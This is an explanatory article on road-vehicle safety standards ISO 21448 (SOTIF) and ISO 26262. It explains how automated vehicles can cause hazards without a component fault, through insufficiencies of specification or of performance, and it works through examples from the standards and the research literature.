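# Specification and performance insufficiencies: how automated vehicles cause hazards without a component fault

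## Hazards in a vehicle with no fault

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of road-vehicle safety that deals with dangerous behaviour in a vehicle where nothing has failed. Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is driving down a wet street at dusk. A pedestrian in a dark coat steps out between two parked vans, and the car does not brake. Investigators check the camera, radar, computer, software and brakes, and find that each worked as built.

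Two explanations remain. The engineers' written requirements may have covered people on crossings and people walking along the kerb, but not someone emerging from between parked vehicles. In that case, the car did what the requirements prescribed, but they were incomplete. Or the requirements may have included braking here, but the camera and its software cannot distinguish a dark coat from a dark background in time. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) calls the first an insufficiency of specification and the second a performance insufficiency. It calls either one a functional insufficiency, and a car can have both kinds at once.

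These terms come from ISO 21448, the international standard on SOTIF. It supplements an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers the more familiar case of a vehicle with a fault.

### Faults, errors and failures

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO adapted it from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and published the first edition in 2011 and the current one in 2018. The standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element of the system (a sensor, a chip, a piece of software) to fail. An active fault produces an error, which is a difference between the value the element holds or computes and the correct value. If the error reaches the element's output, the result is a failure, meaning that the element no longer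 does what its designers intended.

A stuck memory cell in a brake controller is a fault. It causes an error, in this case a stored distance to the car ahead of 80 metres when the true distance is 18. The controller therefore sends no braking command, which is a failure of the controller, and the car keeps moving. ISO 26262 calls this last stage malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or an unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. The design intent is therefore the standard for judging the car.

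Faults are either random or systematic. Random hardware faults come from causes such as wear, heat and radiation. Engineers can't predict when a given chip will develop one, but they can estimate how often such chips do, and can add monitoring or a second channel. Systematic faults enter in design or production, such as a bug in the code or a wrong resistor value on a drawing. Every car built from that design has the fault, and the same circumstances trigger it each time, so a spare copy of the same part gives no protection. Engineers address systematic faults through disciplined development, with reviews, tests and coding rules, and ultimately by changing the design.

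The hazard determines how strict the discipline must be. Analysts rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and how well the driver or others could control it. Together, these ratings determine whether the event gets an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding), or is marked QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

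*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW and its partners applied and extended this method for the company's first system that lets the driver stop watching the road. It illustrates the levels with a simpler product, a lane-keeping assistant. A violent steering movement out of the lane is uncontrollable even with both hands firmly on the wheel, so it needs an ASIL D safety mechanism. Engineers can provide one by capping the steering force, which requires no camera or image processing. The driver will probably correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so it is usually rated QM, and ISO 26262 then places no further demand on the developers. ISO 21448 covers the gentle drift. Under that standard, the developers would set an acceptable rate, for instance one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, and demonstrate it in road tests.

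### The assumption that the intended functionality is safe

Work under ISO 26262 starts with an item definition, which describes the system and what it does, followed by a hazard analysis and risk assessment and then a functional safety concept (ISO, 2018). To find hazards, analysts ask how each function in the description could go wrong. For example, the brakes could come on too hard, too late, without cause or not at all. Every hazard they find this way is a departure from the description, and they have nothing to examine where the description omits something.

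Werling and colleagues illustrate this with potholes. If the item definition requires the automated driving system to slow down on bad road surfaces, analysts can ask what happens if it fails to do so and derive a safety requirement, which engineers then build a mechanism to meet. If the item definition never mentions road surfaces, a car that hits a deep pothole at full speed has performed to specification, so the analysis identifies no malfunction and leads to no safety requirement or mechanism.

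Competent engineers would probably think of potholes from their own experience, but the prescribed procedure would not help them do so. Circumstances that nobody on the team has met are harder to anticipate.

The first edition of ISO 26262 deliberately excluded the nominal performance of electronic systems, even where separate performance standards existed, and gave brake systems and adaptive cruise control as examples (ISO, 2011). This exclusion was defensible for brakes, whose purpose is easy to state, but it is harder to defend for a system that has to interpret a street. ISO 21448 says the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with deviations from it.

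Werling and colleagues see performance insufficiencies as the larger difficulty. A system may be required, for example, to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre in the distance along the road. This written requirement is sensible, but no current perception system meets it with certainty, and anyone who tests long enough will find violations. ISO 26262 works on the principle that developers resolve each error they identify. Developers can make perception errors rarer but cannot eliminate them, and apart from random hardware failures, the standard has little to offer for an element that is sometimes wrong by nature. Werling and colleagues recommend their own framework, so they have some interest in finding the existing standards inadequate. On the pothole problem, at least, ISO's own account of ISO 26262 matches theirs.

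### Older work on accidents without a failed component

Safety engineers in other industries had reached a similar view long before. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, distinguishes component failure accidents from component interaction accidents, in which the parts work but their interactions cause the accident. *System safety* (2018), an essay on her work, quotes her proposal to treat safety "as a control problem rather than a reliability problem". Reliability is the likelihood that a part keeps doing its specified job. If that job is itself dangerous, making the part more reliable makes the hazard more consistent. Redundancy doesn't help either, because two controllers built to the same mistaken requirement will issue the same mistaken command.

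Leveson instead begins with the behaviour that must not occur, such as a car closing on a person in its path, and asks what in the whole system enforces that constraint. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers both the machine and the organisation around it. In remarks reported by the trade magazine Control, she said that "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed" and attributed the trend to growing complexity and tighter coupling between components, which computers and software make worse.

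In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*, Robyn Lutz (1993) studied software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo space probes. Lutz classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. The most common source of these safety-related errors was the requirements. The code often did what the documents specified, but the documents did not match what the spacecraft needed.

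Testers found these errors before launch, so the counts show where dangerous errors came from in two projects, but not how often bad requirements cause accidents. Two probes are also weak evidence about the share of such errors in a modern car. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), is more relevant here. In it, Lutz and Mikulski reject the idea that a good process can find every requirement early, and observe that engineers working on complicated embedded systems keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. If they are right, even a carefully written item definition will be incomplete when the car goes on sale.

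The car standard, ISO 21448, has a direct link to this work, since its bibliography lists Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and a handbook by Leveson and John Thomas on STPA, the hazard analysis method that builds on STAMP. But the older tradition anticipates SOTIF's specification insufficiencies better than its performance insufficiencies. If a camera cannot resolve a dark coat at dusk, the problem is that the camera is not good enough for the street it is on, rather than a bad requirement or an unlucky interaction.

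### From the 2019 specification to the 2022 standard

ISO first dealt with the problem in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a 54-page document published on 9 January 2019. It was a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue ahead of a full standard. ISO put a draft of the full standard to a vote from 20 January to 14 April 2021. It published the 181-page standard as ISO 21448:2022 in June 2022, and the 2019 document lapsed.

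Much of the growth is guidance, but the definitions changed too, mainly, according to ISO, to clarify the hazard model. The 2019 edition has 18 defined terms and the 2022 edition has 34. The 2019 edition used the term "performance limitation", defined as "insufficiencies in the implementation of the intended functionality", with incomplete perception of the scene and a poor decision algorithm as examples. It had no term for a defective specification, although according to its introduction the intended functionality could itself be a cause of danger. Its definition of SOTIF used the phrase "functional insufficiencies" without defining it. The 2022 edition defines insufficiency of specification and performance insufficiency separately, and uses "functional insufficiency" for both.

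The second change concerns the circumstances that expose an insufficiency. In 2022, ISO replaced the 2019 term "triggering event" with "triggering condition", which better fits rain or low sun, and added a note that several conditions can build up gradually. Both editions give the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Only the 2022 edition distinguishes the external condition from the system's weakness. It identifies the circumstance that leads to the misidentification as the triggering condition and attributes the performance insufficiency, such as inaccurate perception, to the braking system.

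The 2019 definition of SOTIF listed two sources of hazard, functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The 2022 definition lists only functional insufficiencies "of the intended functionality or its implementation". The standard still covers misuse, but as something that can trigger a hazard or make one harder to control. If a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car ignores a stop sign, the misuse now counts as part of the triggering condition.

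### Scope, levels of driving automation and the operational design domain

ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on the vehicle's awareness of its situation and that awareness comes from complex sensors and processing algorithms. The standard is intended for emergency braking and similar interventions, and for all driving automation from level 1 to level 5, in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It also covers remote operation, and communication with a back office that affects the vehicle's decisions, if either can lead to a hazard. According to ISO, the causes of hazards that the standard addresses are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

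The standard excludes faults, which ISO 26262 covers (though whether an insufficiency is itself a sort of fault is disputed), and cyberattacks, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. It also excludes harm that comes directly from a technology, such as eye damage from the beam of a lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. Deliberate abuse of a feature is excluded too, as are electric shock, fire and similar dangers unless the intended functionality directly causes them. ISO did not write the standard for established systems such as airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted methods of design and testing.

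The levels of driving automation, which ISO takes from the engineering society SAE International, describe who does what:

| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | The driver | The driver | The driver | Not relevant |
| 1 (assistance) | Shared: the system does one, the driver the other | The driver | The driver | Restricted |
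| 2 (partial) | The system | The driver | The driver | Restricted |
| 3 (conditional) | The system | The system | A user who is ready to take over | Restricted |
| 4 (high) | The system | The system | The system | Restricted |
| 5 (full) | The system | The system | The system | Unrestricted |

Insufficiencies matter most from level 3 up, where the system watches the road instead of a driver. Up to level 2, the driver may notice a pedestrian the system missed, whatever the reason. The 2019 SOTIF specification concentrated on emergency systems and levels 1 and 2, and stated only that higher levels might need additional measures. The scope was extended to every level in 2022.

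It also covered those for which the two standards are hardest to keep apart. The lane-keeping assistant's division, with a force limiter to handle violent movement and the driver to handle gentle movement, assumes that the driver is paying attention. Werling and colleagues argue that this division no longer works at level 3, because every component that helps to recognise a dangerous scene and react to it must then meet high demands on both freedom from faults and performance.

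The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain, or ODD, the specific conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to work. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, for example, drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. An ODD can include weather, place and time of day, and ISO extends it to conditions of the automated system itself, such as its speed and the capabilities of its sensors. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified". An ODD is therefore part of a written specification, which engineers can get wrong or leave incomplete.

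### The revisions under way

Both standards are being revised. ISO moved ISO 21448:2022 to stage 90.92, "to be revised", on 14 October 2025. *Road vehicles*, the project entry from the German standards institute DIN, lists the revision as starting the same day under ISO's working group on functional safety, which is also revising ISO 26262. By 3 July 2026 the project had reached the study of a working draft, an early stage. ISO was still describing the project's scope in the words of the 2022 edition, perhaps only because nobody had rewritten it yet.

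The revision of ISO 26262 is further along. According to DIN, work on the new Part 3, which contains the item definition, began on 21 October 2024, and its title is changing from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The catalogue entries for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, and *Part 10*, on general guidelines, list a twelve-week ballot on the draft standard opening on 14 October 2026. The scope of each draft still excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, as the first edition did in 2011.

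## How an insufficiency leads to harm

A camera that cannot pick out a dark coat at dusk causes no harm on an empty road. Someone gets hurt only if a pedestrian is there, the software misses them, the car keeps going and nobody prevents the collision. ISO arranges such steps in a chain called the SOTIF cause and effect model. The chain runs from functional insufficiency and triggering condition through output insufficiency, hazardous behaviour, hazard and hazardous event to harm.

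### The insufficiency and its trigger

An insufficiency of specification (clause 3.12) is one of the two kinds of functional insufficiency (3.8). It is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. One of ISO's examples is an adaptive cruise control whose following distance is incompletely specified, so the car drives too close to the one in front. "Specification" here includes requirements that engineers derive from safety analyses or from assumptions about other systems, even if their company keeps these in a separate database under another name.

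A performance insufficiency (3.22) is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way. ISO mentions limited computing performance, sensor range and actuation. Non-electronic parts can also be the source of the limitation. For example, the optical properties of a windscreen can affect the camera behind it.

Both definitions require a dangerous consequence. A camera that performs poorly in dim light has a performance insufficiency only if that weakness contributes to dangerous behaviour in some scene. Until analysts have established that link, ISO calls the weakness a "potential performance insufficiency". ISO treats gaps in a specification the same way.

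ISO defines the intended functionality (3.14) as the "specified functionality" of the whole vehicle. The term therefore refers only to what is specified, which is narrower than its ordinary English meaning. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that society's demands, the engineers' intention and the resulting specification can all differ.

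A triggering condition (3.30) is a "specific condition of a scenario" that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane on a curved road. The radar detects that vehicle late. The radar has this limitation on every trip, but it makes no difference until the car meets a slower vehicle in its lane on a bend.

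### The vehicle and its elements

An insufficiency can be in the description of what the whole car should do (the vehicle level) or in a single element (the element level). *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives examples of both. A specification that prescribes too little braking for some situation is insufficient at the vehicle level. A specification that gives the object detector a range too short for the operational design domain is insufficient at the element level. A detector that misses too many obstacles has a performance insufficiency, also at the element level.

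At the vehicle level, activating an insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour. In an element, it first leads to an output insufficiency, such as a missed pedestrian, which contributes to hazardous behaviour either alone or together with output insufficiencies from other elements. ISO is slightly inconsistent about where performance insufficiencies can lie. The scope clause mentions them only in elements, while a note to 3.8 seems to allow them at both levels.

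ISO calls an element's insufficiency single-point (3.28) if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour once triggered, and multiple-point (3.19) if it does so only together with insufficiencies of other elements. Which type it is depends on the system's architecture. Suppose a car has a camera and a radar and brakes when either one detects a pedestrian. If the camera has trouble detecting people in dark coats, that insufficiency is multiple-point, because the radar has to miss the pedestrian too. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect a pedestrian, perhaps to prevent false alarms, the same insufficiency is single-point. A second sensor also helps less if one condition, such as heavy rain, degrades both.

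### From hazardous behaviour to harm

Hazardous behaviour is something the whole vehicle does or omits, such as failing to brake. A hazard (3.11) is a "potential source of harm" that this behaviour causes. ISO took this definition from ISO 26262 and replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous".

For the last links in the chain, hazardous event and harm, ISO relies on the older standard's definitions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) presents them alongside the newer ones. A hazardous event is the combination of a hazard and an operational situation, such as a failure to brake with a pedestrian in the lane. Harm is injury or damage to people's health. A robotaxi that drives into wet concrete, one of the incidents the paper lists, has therefore caused no harm in this sense if nobody is hurt.

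ISO treats the hazard as the source of harm, and the surrounding scene and the failure of the people involved to gain control as contributing factors. A driver who should be watching but isn't is one such factor. ISO calls this inattention indirect misuse because it makes hazardous behaviour harder to control but does not cause it.

The equipment meant to catch indirect misuse can also have an insufficiency, and definitions 3.12, 3.22 and 3.30 each include this as a second case. ISO's example is a level 2 motorway assistant with a camera that monitors the driver. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, and another prevents the camera from detecting that the driver has stopped paying attention. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver in the same scenario.

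### Ice falling from a truck

One scene can activate several kinds of insufficiency. Putze and colleagues describe an automated car behind a truck carrying plates of ice. The car's sensors can only partly observe the load of a vehicle ahead, which is a performance insufficiency in sensing. Its specification also prescribes an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for a falling load, which is an insufficiency of specification in planning.

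The sensing problem comes first. Ice on the truck is the triggering condition, and the hazardous behaviour is an omission, because the car does not adjust its distance from the truck. The unadjusted distance is the hazard. Nobody is in immediate danger until the ice starts to fall, which turns the hazard into a hazardous event. If the plates of ice hit the car, they may injure the people inside.

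For the planning problem, the falling ice is itself the triggering condition. The car now takes evasive action, which can be the right response but may endanger a vehicle in the next lane or make the car swerve dangerously. People could be injured in a collision with that vehicle, in a rollover or in a crash with oncoming traffic. The ice could also still hit them if a basic collision-avoidance system cuts the manoeuvre short.

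The falling ice therefore completes the hazardous event for one insufficiency and triggers the other, so an analyst who labels it a triggering condition has to name the insufficiency it activates. Better sensors would let the car keep a safer distance, but the bad manoeuvre would remain in the specification.

ISO's examples sometimes treat a collision as the hazard. Putze and colleagues prefer an earlier point, such as the unadjusted distance, because analysts can then consider measures that can act until impact, including emergency braking.

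### Calculating the rate of hazardous behaviour

Engineers can use the chain to calculate the hourly rate of hazardous behaviour. For each triggering condition T, they multiply three quantities: λ(T), the number of times per hour that the car meets the condition; P(O | T), the probability that an element then gives an insufficient output O; and P(B | O, T), the probability that this output produces hazardous behaviour B. They then add up the results for all triggering conditions.

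Rate of hazardous behaviour = Σ λ(T) × P(O | T) × P(B | O, T)

In a hypothetical example, a car meets a certain triggering condition once per 1,000 hours. Its detector gives an insufficient output in 5% of these cases, and the rest of the system fails to compensate in 20% of those. Uncompensated insufficient outputs therefore occur at a rate of 1/1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 per hour, or once per 100,000 hours.

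If the detector is capable enough but its specification is wrong for this condition, it will do the wrong thing almost every time. The 5% then becomes nearly 100%, and the rate rises twentyfold to about 2 in 10,000 per hour. If the mistake is in the specification of the whole vehicle, the other elements contribute to the same wrong behaviour, so the 20% rises too. This comparison assumes that both kinds of insufficiency are triggered equally often, but the conditions omitted from real specifications may be rarer.

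Putze and colleagues propose a similar but longer sum that extends to harm. They add up the probabilities of all known combinations of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event that could lead to a given harm. For each combination, they multiply the probability of the trigger by that of the behaviour given the trigger, the event given both, and the harm given all three. The result is an upper bound because triggers can coincide. If rain and dusk both contribute to the same hazardous event, for example, its probability is counted twice.

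A worked example in ISO's Annex C.2 works backwards from an acceptable rate of harm to how often the hazardous behaviour behind it may occur. It divides the rate of harm by three probabilities, for the hazardous scenario, its controllability and the severity of the outcome. This tolerable rate then determines how much testing is enough. For a tolerable rate of one occurrence per 100,000 hours and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 300,000 hours of testing.

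Putze and colleagues criticise this example on three grounds. First, each probability should depend on all the earlier links in the chain, but ISO's notation conditions it only on the one before. Second, the calculation allows for only one hazardous behaviour, although both chains in the ice example can end with plates striking the car and would have to share a single allowance. Third, ISO assumes that the probabilities are known from field data, as if they were the same for every system, but a car that can drive itself only when following another vehicle will spend more time behind trucks than one without that restriction.

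The first objection matters because the conditions that trigger an insufficiency often overlap with those that make its effects dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that the colour of an obstacle affects what a camera records but not the consequences of failing to brake, while the friction of the road affects the consequences but not the image. The obstacle's presence affects both. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) cites ISO's instruction to take this statistical dependence into account. In the ice example, plates fall during a tiny share of driving time, but much more often when the car is behind a truck carrying them. Multiplying the overall frequencies of the two conditions would badly understate the risk.

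### The missing definition of hazardous behaviour

Putze and colleagues also found that ISO's definitions are circular. ISO defines hazards, triggering conditions and both kinds of insufficiency in terms of hazardous behaviour, but neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour. The diagrams suggest that it is behaviour which can lead to a hazard and which results from a functional insufficiency activated by a triggering condition. This would not work as a definition, because analysts would have to know whether a functional insufficiency caused a behaviour to decide whether the behaviour is hazardous, and they would have to know whether the behaviour is hazardous to decide whether a limitation is a functional insufficiency. The problem also affects the definition of SOTIF, which relies on hazards and functional insufficiencies.

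Putze and colleagues repair the definitions by starting from harm and working backwards. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of safety standards. Hazardous behaviour is then "behavior of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", and the definitions of triggering conditions and insufficiencies can build on that. They make similar repairs elsewhere. For example, ISO 26262 defines exposure in terms of a "failure mode", which makes no sense for a vehicle in which nothing has failed, so they refer to hazardous behaviour instead. They also propose to count the automated system as able to control a hazardous event, since at higher levels of automation there may be no driver to do so.

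The repair removes the circularity with few drawbacks, but it does not specify how bad a behaviour must be to count as hazardous. Almost anything a car does can lead to harm in some scene, and braking a quarter of a second late may or may not matter. ISO lets developers decide this themselves. According to a note to 3.1, an acceptance criterion, which states what level of risk is tolerable, can include physical parameters that define when a behaviour is hazardous. Two companies with the same camera could therefore set different thresholds and disagree about whether it has a performance insufficiency.

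### Errors as patterns over time

ISO's model links an output insufficiency to hazardous behaviour without specifying how long the bad output lasts. A perception system produces a new output many times a second. If it misses a stopped vehicle in one camera image or lidar scan, the car may briefly stop braking and then brake slightly harder to compensate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that such a brief error is seldom hazardous, and that engineers need to describe which patterns of error are hazardous.

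STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model, refines ISO's model. It replaces the single bad output with a hazardous error sequence, a series of errors over time that causes hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of these sequences, such as every approach to an obstacle in which the detector misses it for more than a given number of frames. One sequence can lead to another, as when perception errors cause errors in predicting what other road users will do, which in turn cause planning errors.

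In a companion method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), engineers trace these patterns backwards from a collision. They work out which interruptions of braking could cause it, and then which sequences of missed detections could cause those interruptions.

In the main case study, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It is supposed to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short. This takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames at ten frames per second. Whenever the detector loses the stopped vehicle, the car stops braking and accelerates back towards its original speed. Once it sees the vehicle again, it can brake at up to 8 m/s². Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated how long braking has to be interrupted, in total, before the car could crash at a given speed. They then assigned the impact speeds to the severity classes of ISO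 26262, from S0 (lowest) to S3 (highest):

| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) | S2 |
| 3.57 to 7.83 s | 15 m/s (54 km/h) | S3 |

In this model, fewer than 19 missed detections in the 150 frames cannot cause a collision. With 19 or more, the outcome depends on when they occur. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to a crash at 6 m/s, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to a crash at the same speed. If the car failed to detect the vehicle for only the first six seconds, it could still stop in time, because full braking from 15 m/s takes about 14 metres. A limit on the number of missed frames is therefore cautious, because it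 also rules out many harmless sequences.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the approach on WISE-ADS, a real automated driving system running in a detailed simulator. They adjusted the model to this system, which normally completes the stop within 56 frames. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. The system's tracker would compensate for nine of these, because it keeps an object in memory for a while after the detector loses it. They then deleted between 23 and 27 consecutive detections at the moment the model identified as worst, and ran each number 100 times. No runs with 23 missed frames ended in a collision, but 17% of runs with 24 did, as did every run with 27.

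The prediction was conservative, mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the interruption, which the simulated car did not do. This is good evidence that short gaps in detection can be harmless and slightly longer ones disastrous. The threshold of 24 frames applies only to this system in this braking manoeuvre, and the researchers had inserted the missed detections themselves.

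In the rate formula, P(O | T) therefore has to be the probability of a dangerous pattern of misses rather than of a single missed frame. These probabilities can differ greatly. As another invented example, suppose a detector misses the stopped vehicle of the first case study in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, 19 or more would occur in roughly 1 approach in 5,000. If the detector instead detected 95% of vehicles in every frame and never detected the other 5%, perhaps because of their unusual shape, it would still miss 5% of frames overall, but 1 approach in 20 would contain a dangerous pattern. The cause of a miss often persists from one frame to the next, so testers need to record how misses cluster as well as how many there are.

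Czarnecki and Kuwajima also doubt that engineers can always identify the triggering conditions that the formula sums over. A detector based on a neural network may miss an object because of its surroundings or a property of the image that nobody can describe. To prove the cause, engineers might need a second image that differs only in the suspected condition, and they often cannot make one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead propose dividing driving into categories, for example by weather, road layout and type of vehicle ahead. Testers would estimate how often dangerous patterns occur in each category, multiply that by how often the car encounters the category, and add up the results.

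This approach avoids a weakness of the sum that Putze and colleagues propose, which covers only identified triggers. But it depends on test data that represent each category well, including its rare and unidentified triggers. It is also less useful to engineers making repairs, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that knowing the cause of an error can make the underlying insufficiency easier to fix.

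## Insufficiencies of specification

ISO's definition of an insufficiency of specification covers three cases without distinguishing between them. Engineers may leave a behaviour out of the specification, specify the wrong behaviour, or specify the right behaviour for the whole car but give one of its elements a requirement too weak to produce it.

Omissions, such as the missing rule about potholes, are hard to notice because the specification contains no sentence to object to. When the car meets a situation nobody thought of, it still acts, usually by following its other rules.

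If a specification prescribes a wrong behaviour, a reviewer can see it in the text, but a vehicle that behaves this way will pass a test against the specification. Koopman and Widen list a driving automation system whose developers programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), which is illegal and led to a safety recall in the United States. Other wrong behaviours seem prudent, such as braking when a car driven remotely by a person loses its network connection. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) describes this as the simplest fallback, but the vehicle behind may then run into the car, and the probability of this in a simulation was too high to neglect. The paper treats this fallback as an insufficiency of specification because it cannot deal safely with a foreseeable situation.

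Errors in the requirements for a single element are less obvious, since the requirement for the car can be good. They usually come from an assumption the engineers made about the world when they derived the element's requirements from the car's.

### What a specification takes for granted

The software researcher Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine that engineers build from the environment in which it will work. A requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment, for example that a lift stops level with the floor. The machine cannot bring this about directly, because all it can do is read sensors and switch a motor on and off. A specification, S, prescribes what it must do with those. To get from S to R, engineers also need facts about the environment, which Jackson calls E. He writes the relation as

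E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from E and S without any further knowledge of the environment. Jackson developed the framework with Pamela Zave, who writes that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation as the Zave–Jackson validation formula.

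In Jackson's lift, a sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A machine that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore halt the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If mechanical wear later lets the car travel 12 inches after the motor stops, the machine still meets S, and R still follows logically from E and S, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor. E is no longer true, and checking the software or the logic will not reveal this.

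Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a serious incident involving an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in rain. The plane's braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. This assumption is false when a plane aquaplanes, because it can then move fast without its wheels turning.

His other example is a hypothetical controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up. The designers assume that a faster engine means the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to set off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the controller could release the brake of a car that nobody intends to move.

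### A detector that is good enough in the dry

The same thing can happen with a pedestrian detector. The figures in this example are illustrative. Engineers want a car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) to stop before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its lane. They calculate how far ahead the detector must work from the stopping distance, where v is the speed, t the reaction time of the system and a the deceleration:

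Stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the car covers 8.3 metres before it starts to brake. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 23.1 metres to stop, for a total of about 31 metres. The engineers add a margin and require the detector to find pedestrians at 35 metres, and the supplier delivers one that does so every time.

On a wet road the same car brakes at only 4 m/s². Its braking distance grows to 34.7 metres and its stopping distance to about 43 metres. If it detects the pedestrian at 35 metres, it will hit them at about 29 km/h.

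In Jackson's terms, R is that the car stops in time, S is that the detector works at 35 metres and the car reacts within half a second, and E is that the car brakes at 6 m/s². The wet road makes E false. The detector has no performance insufficiency relative to its requirement. Better compliance wouldn't help, because the requirement is too weak.

Whether this is an insufficiency depends on the operational design domain. If the developers exclude wet roads, 35 metres is enough, but the car then has to recognise a wet road and respond safely to it. Koopman and Widen point out that this can be difficult when heavy rain falls on a day with a sunny forecast. If the developers include wet roads, they need a longer detection range or a lower speed in the wet. At 53 km/h, 35 metres would be just enough.

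An analyst who looks only for conditions that confuse the camera will miss this problem. Czarnecki and Kuwajima hold that a triggering condition must affect the system's input, and a camera does not register friction. The detector reports the same pedestrian at the same distance on both roads. Under their scheme, analysts should find the lack of grip when they study the consequences of braking, and somebody must then account for it in the detector's requirement.

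### Open traffic and unwritten rules

Wet roads are easy to anticipate, but public roads also contain many things that are harder to foresee, and Jackson gives a general reason for this. Engineers design a computer keyboard so that it is always clear whether a key has been pressed, but the rest of the world isn't designed this way. People may not even agree on whether one car hit another. General statements about such an environment can have, in Jackson's words, "an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases".

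The new system also makes some assumptions false. Jackson says traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict once a system is in operation. For example, if pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop for them, they may step out more often than the designers assumed.

Drivers also follow unwritten rules. Koopman and Widen describe a lane that looks open but is meant for construction vehicles, which a person can work out from the "road closed" signs in the lanes beside it. A driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead may take another route to stay out of the fire engines' way. Drivers sometimes have to break normal rules to make room for an emergency vehicle. A robotaxi can avoid every collision in these situations and still obstruct construction crews or emergency responders.

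Traffic law fills only some of the gaps in a specification, and it can make the behaviour harder to specify. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to be able to comply with traffic rules on their own. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), this wording, taken literally, implies that a system could lose its permit as soon as it breaks a rule. A developer who followed that reading might specify a car that does not make way for an ambulance when doing so would break a rule.

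The German ordinance that implements the law requires a functional specification and accepts it as state of the art if it follows the concept phase of ISO 26262. According to the same review, this is a confusion, because the item definition in ISO 26262 differs considerably from the specification of the functionality that ISO 21448 requires. As the ordinance is worded, a manufacturer could apparently satisfy this provision by following a standard that assumes the intended functionality is safe.

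Several groups are trying to describe good driving more systematically. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), which approaches the safety of automated driving through the vehicle's behaviour, draws on a taxonomy of behaviours from the British standards body BSI and on the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance for evaluating behavioural competencies. It also cites work on traceable behaviour specifications that uses an ontology, a formal description of concepts and how they relate. A common vocabulary makes it easier to compare two specifications and notice that one omits a behaviour, such as giving way to a fire engine, but someone still has to decide what the car should do in that situation. When developers specify a component partly through its training data, many of their assumptions are also never written down.

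### How analysts look for gaps

If the assumptions are written down, analysts can challenge them one at a time. Van Lamsweerde recommends obstacle analysis, in which analysts suppose that a doubtful assumption is false and ask what could make it so. They break down each answer until experts can judge how likely and how serious it is. Then they change the assumption or add a requirement.

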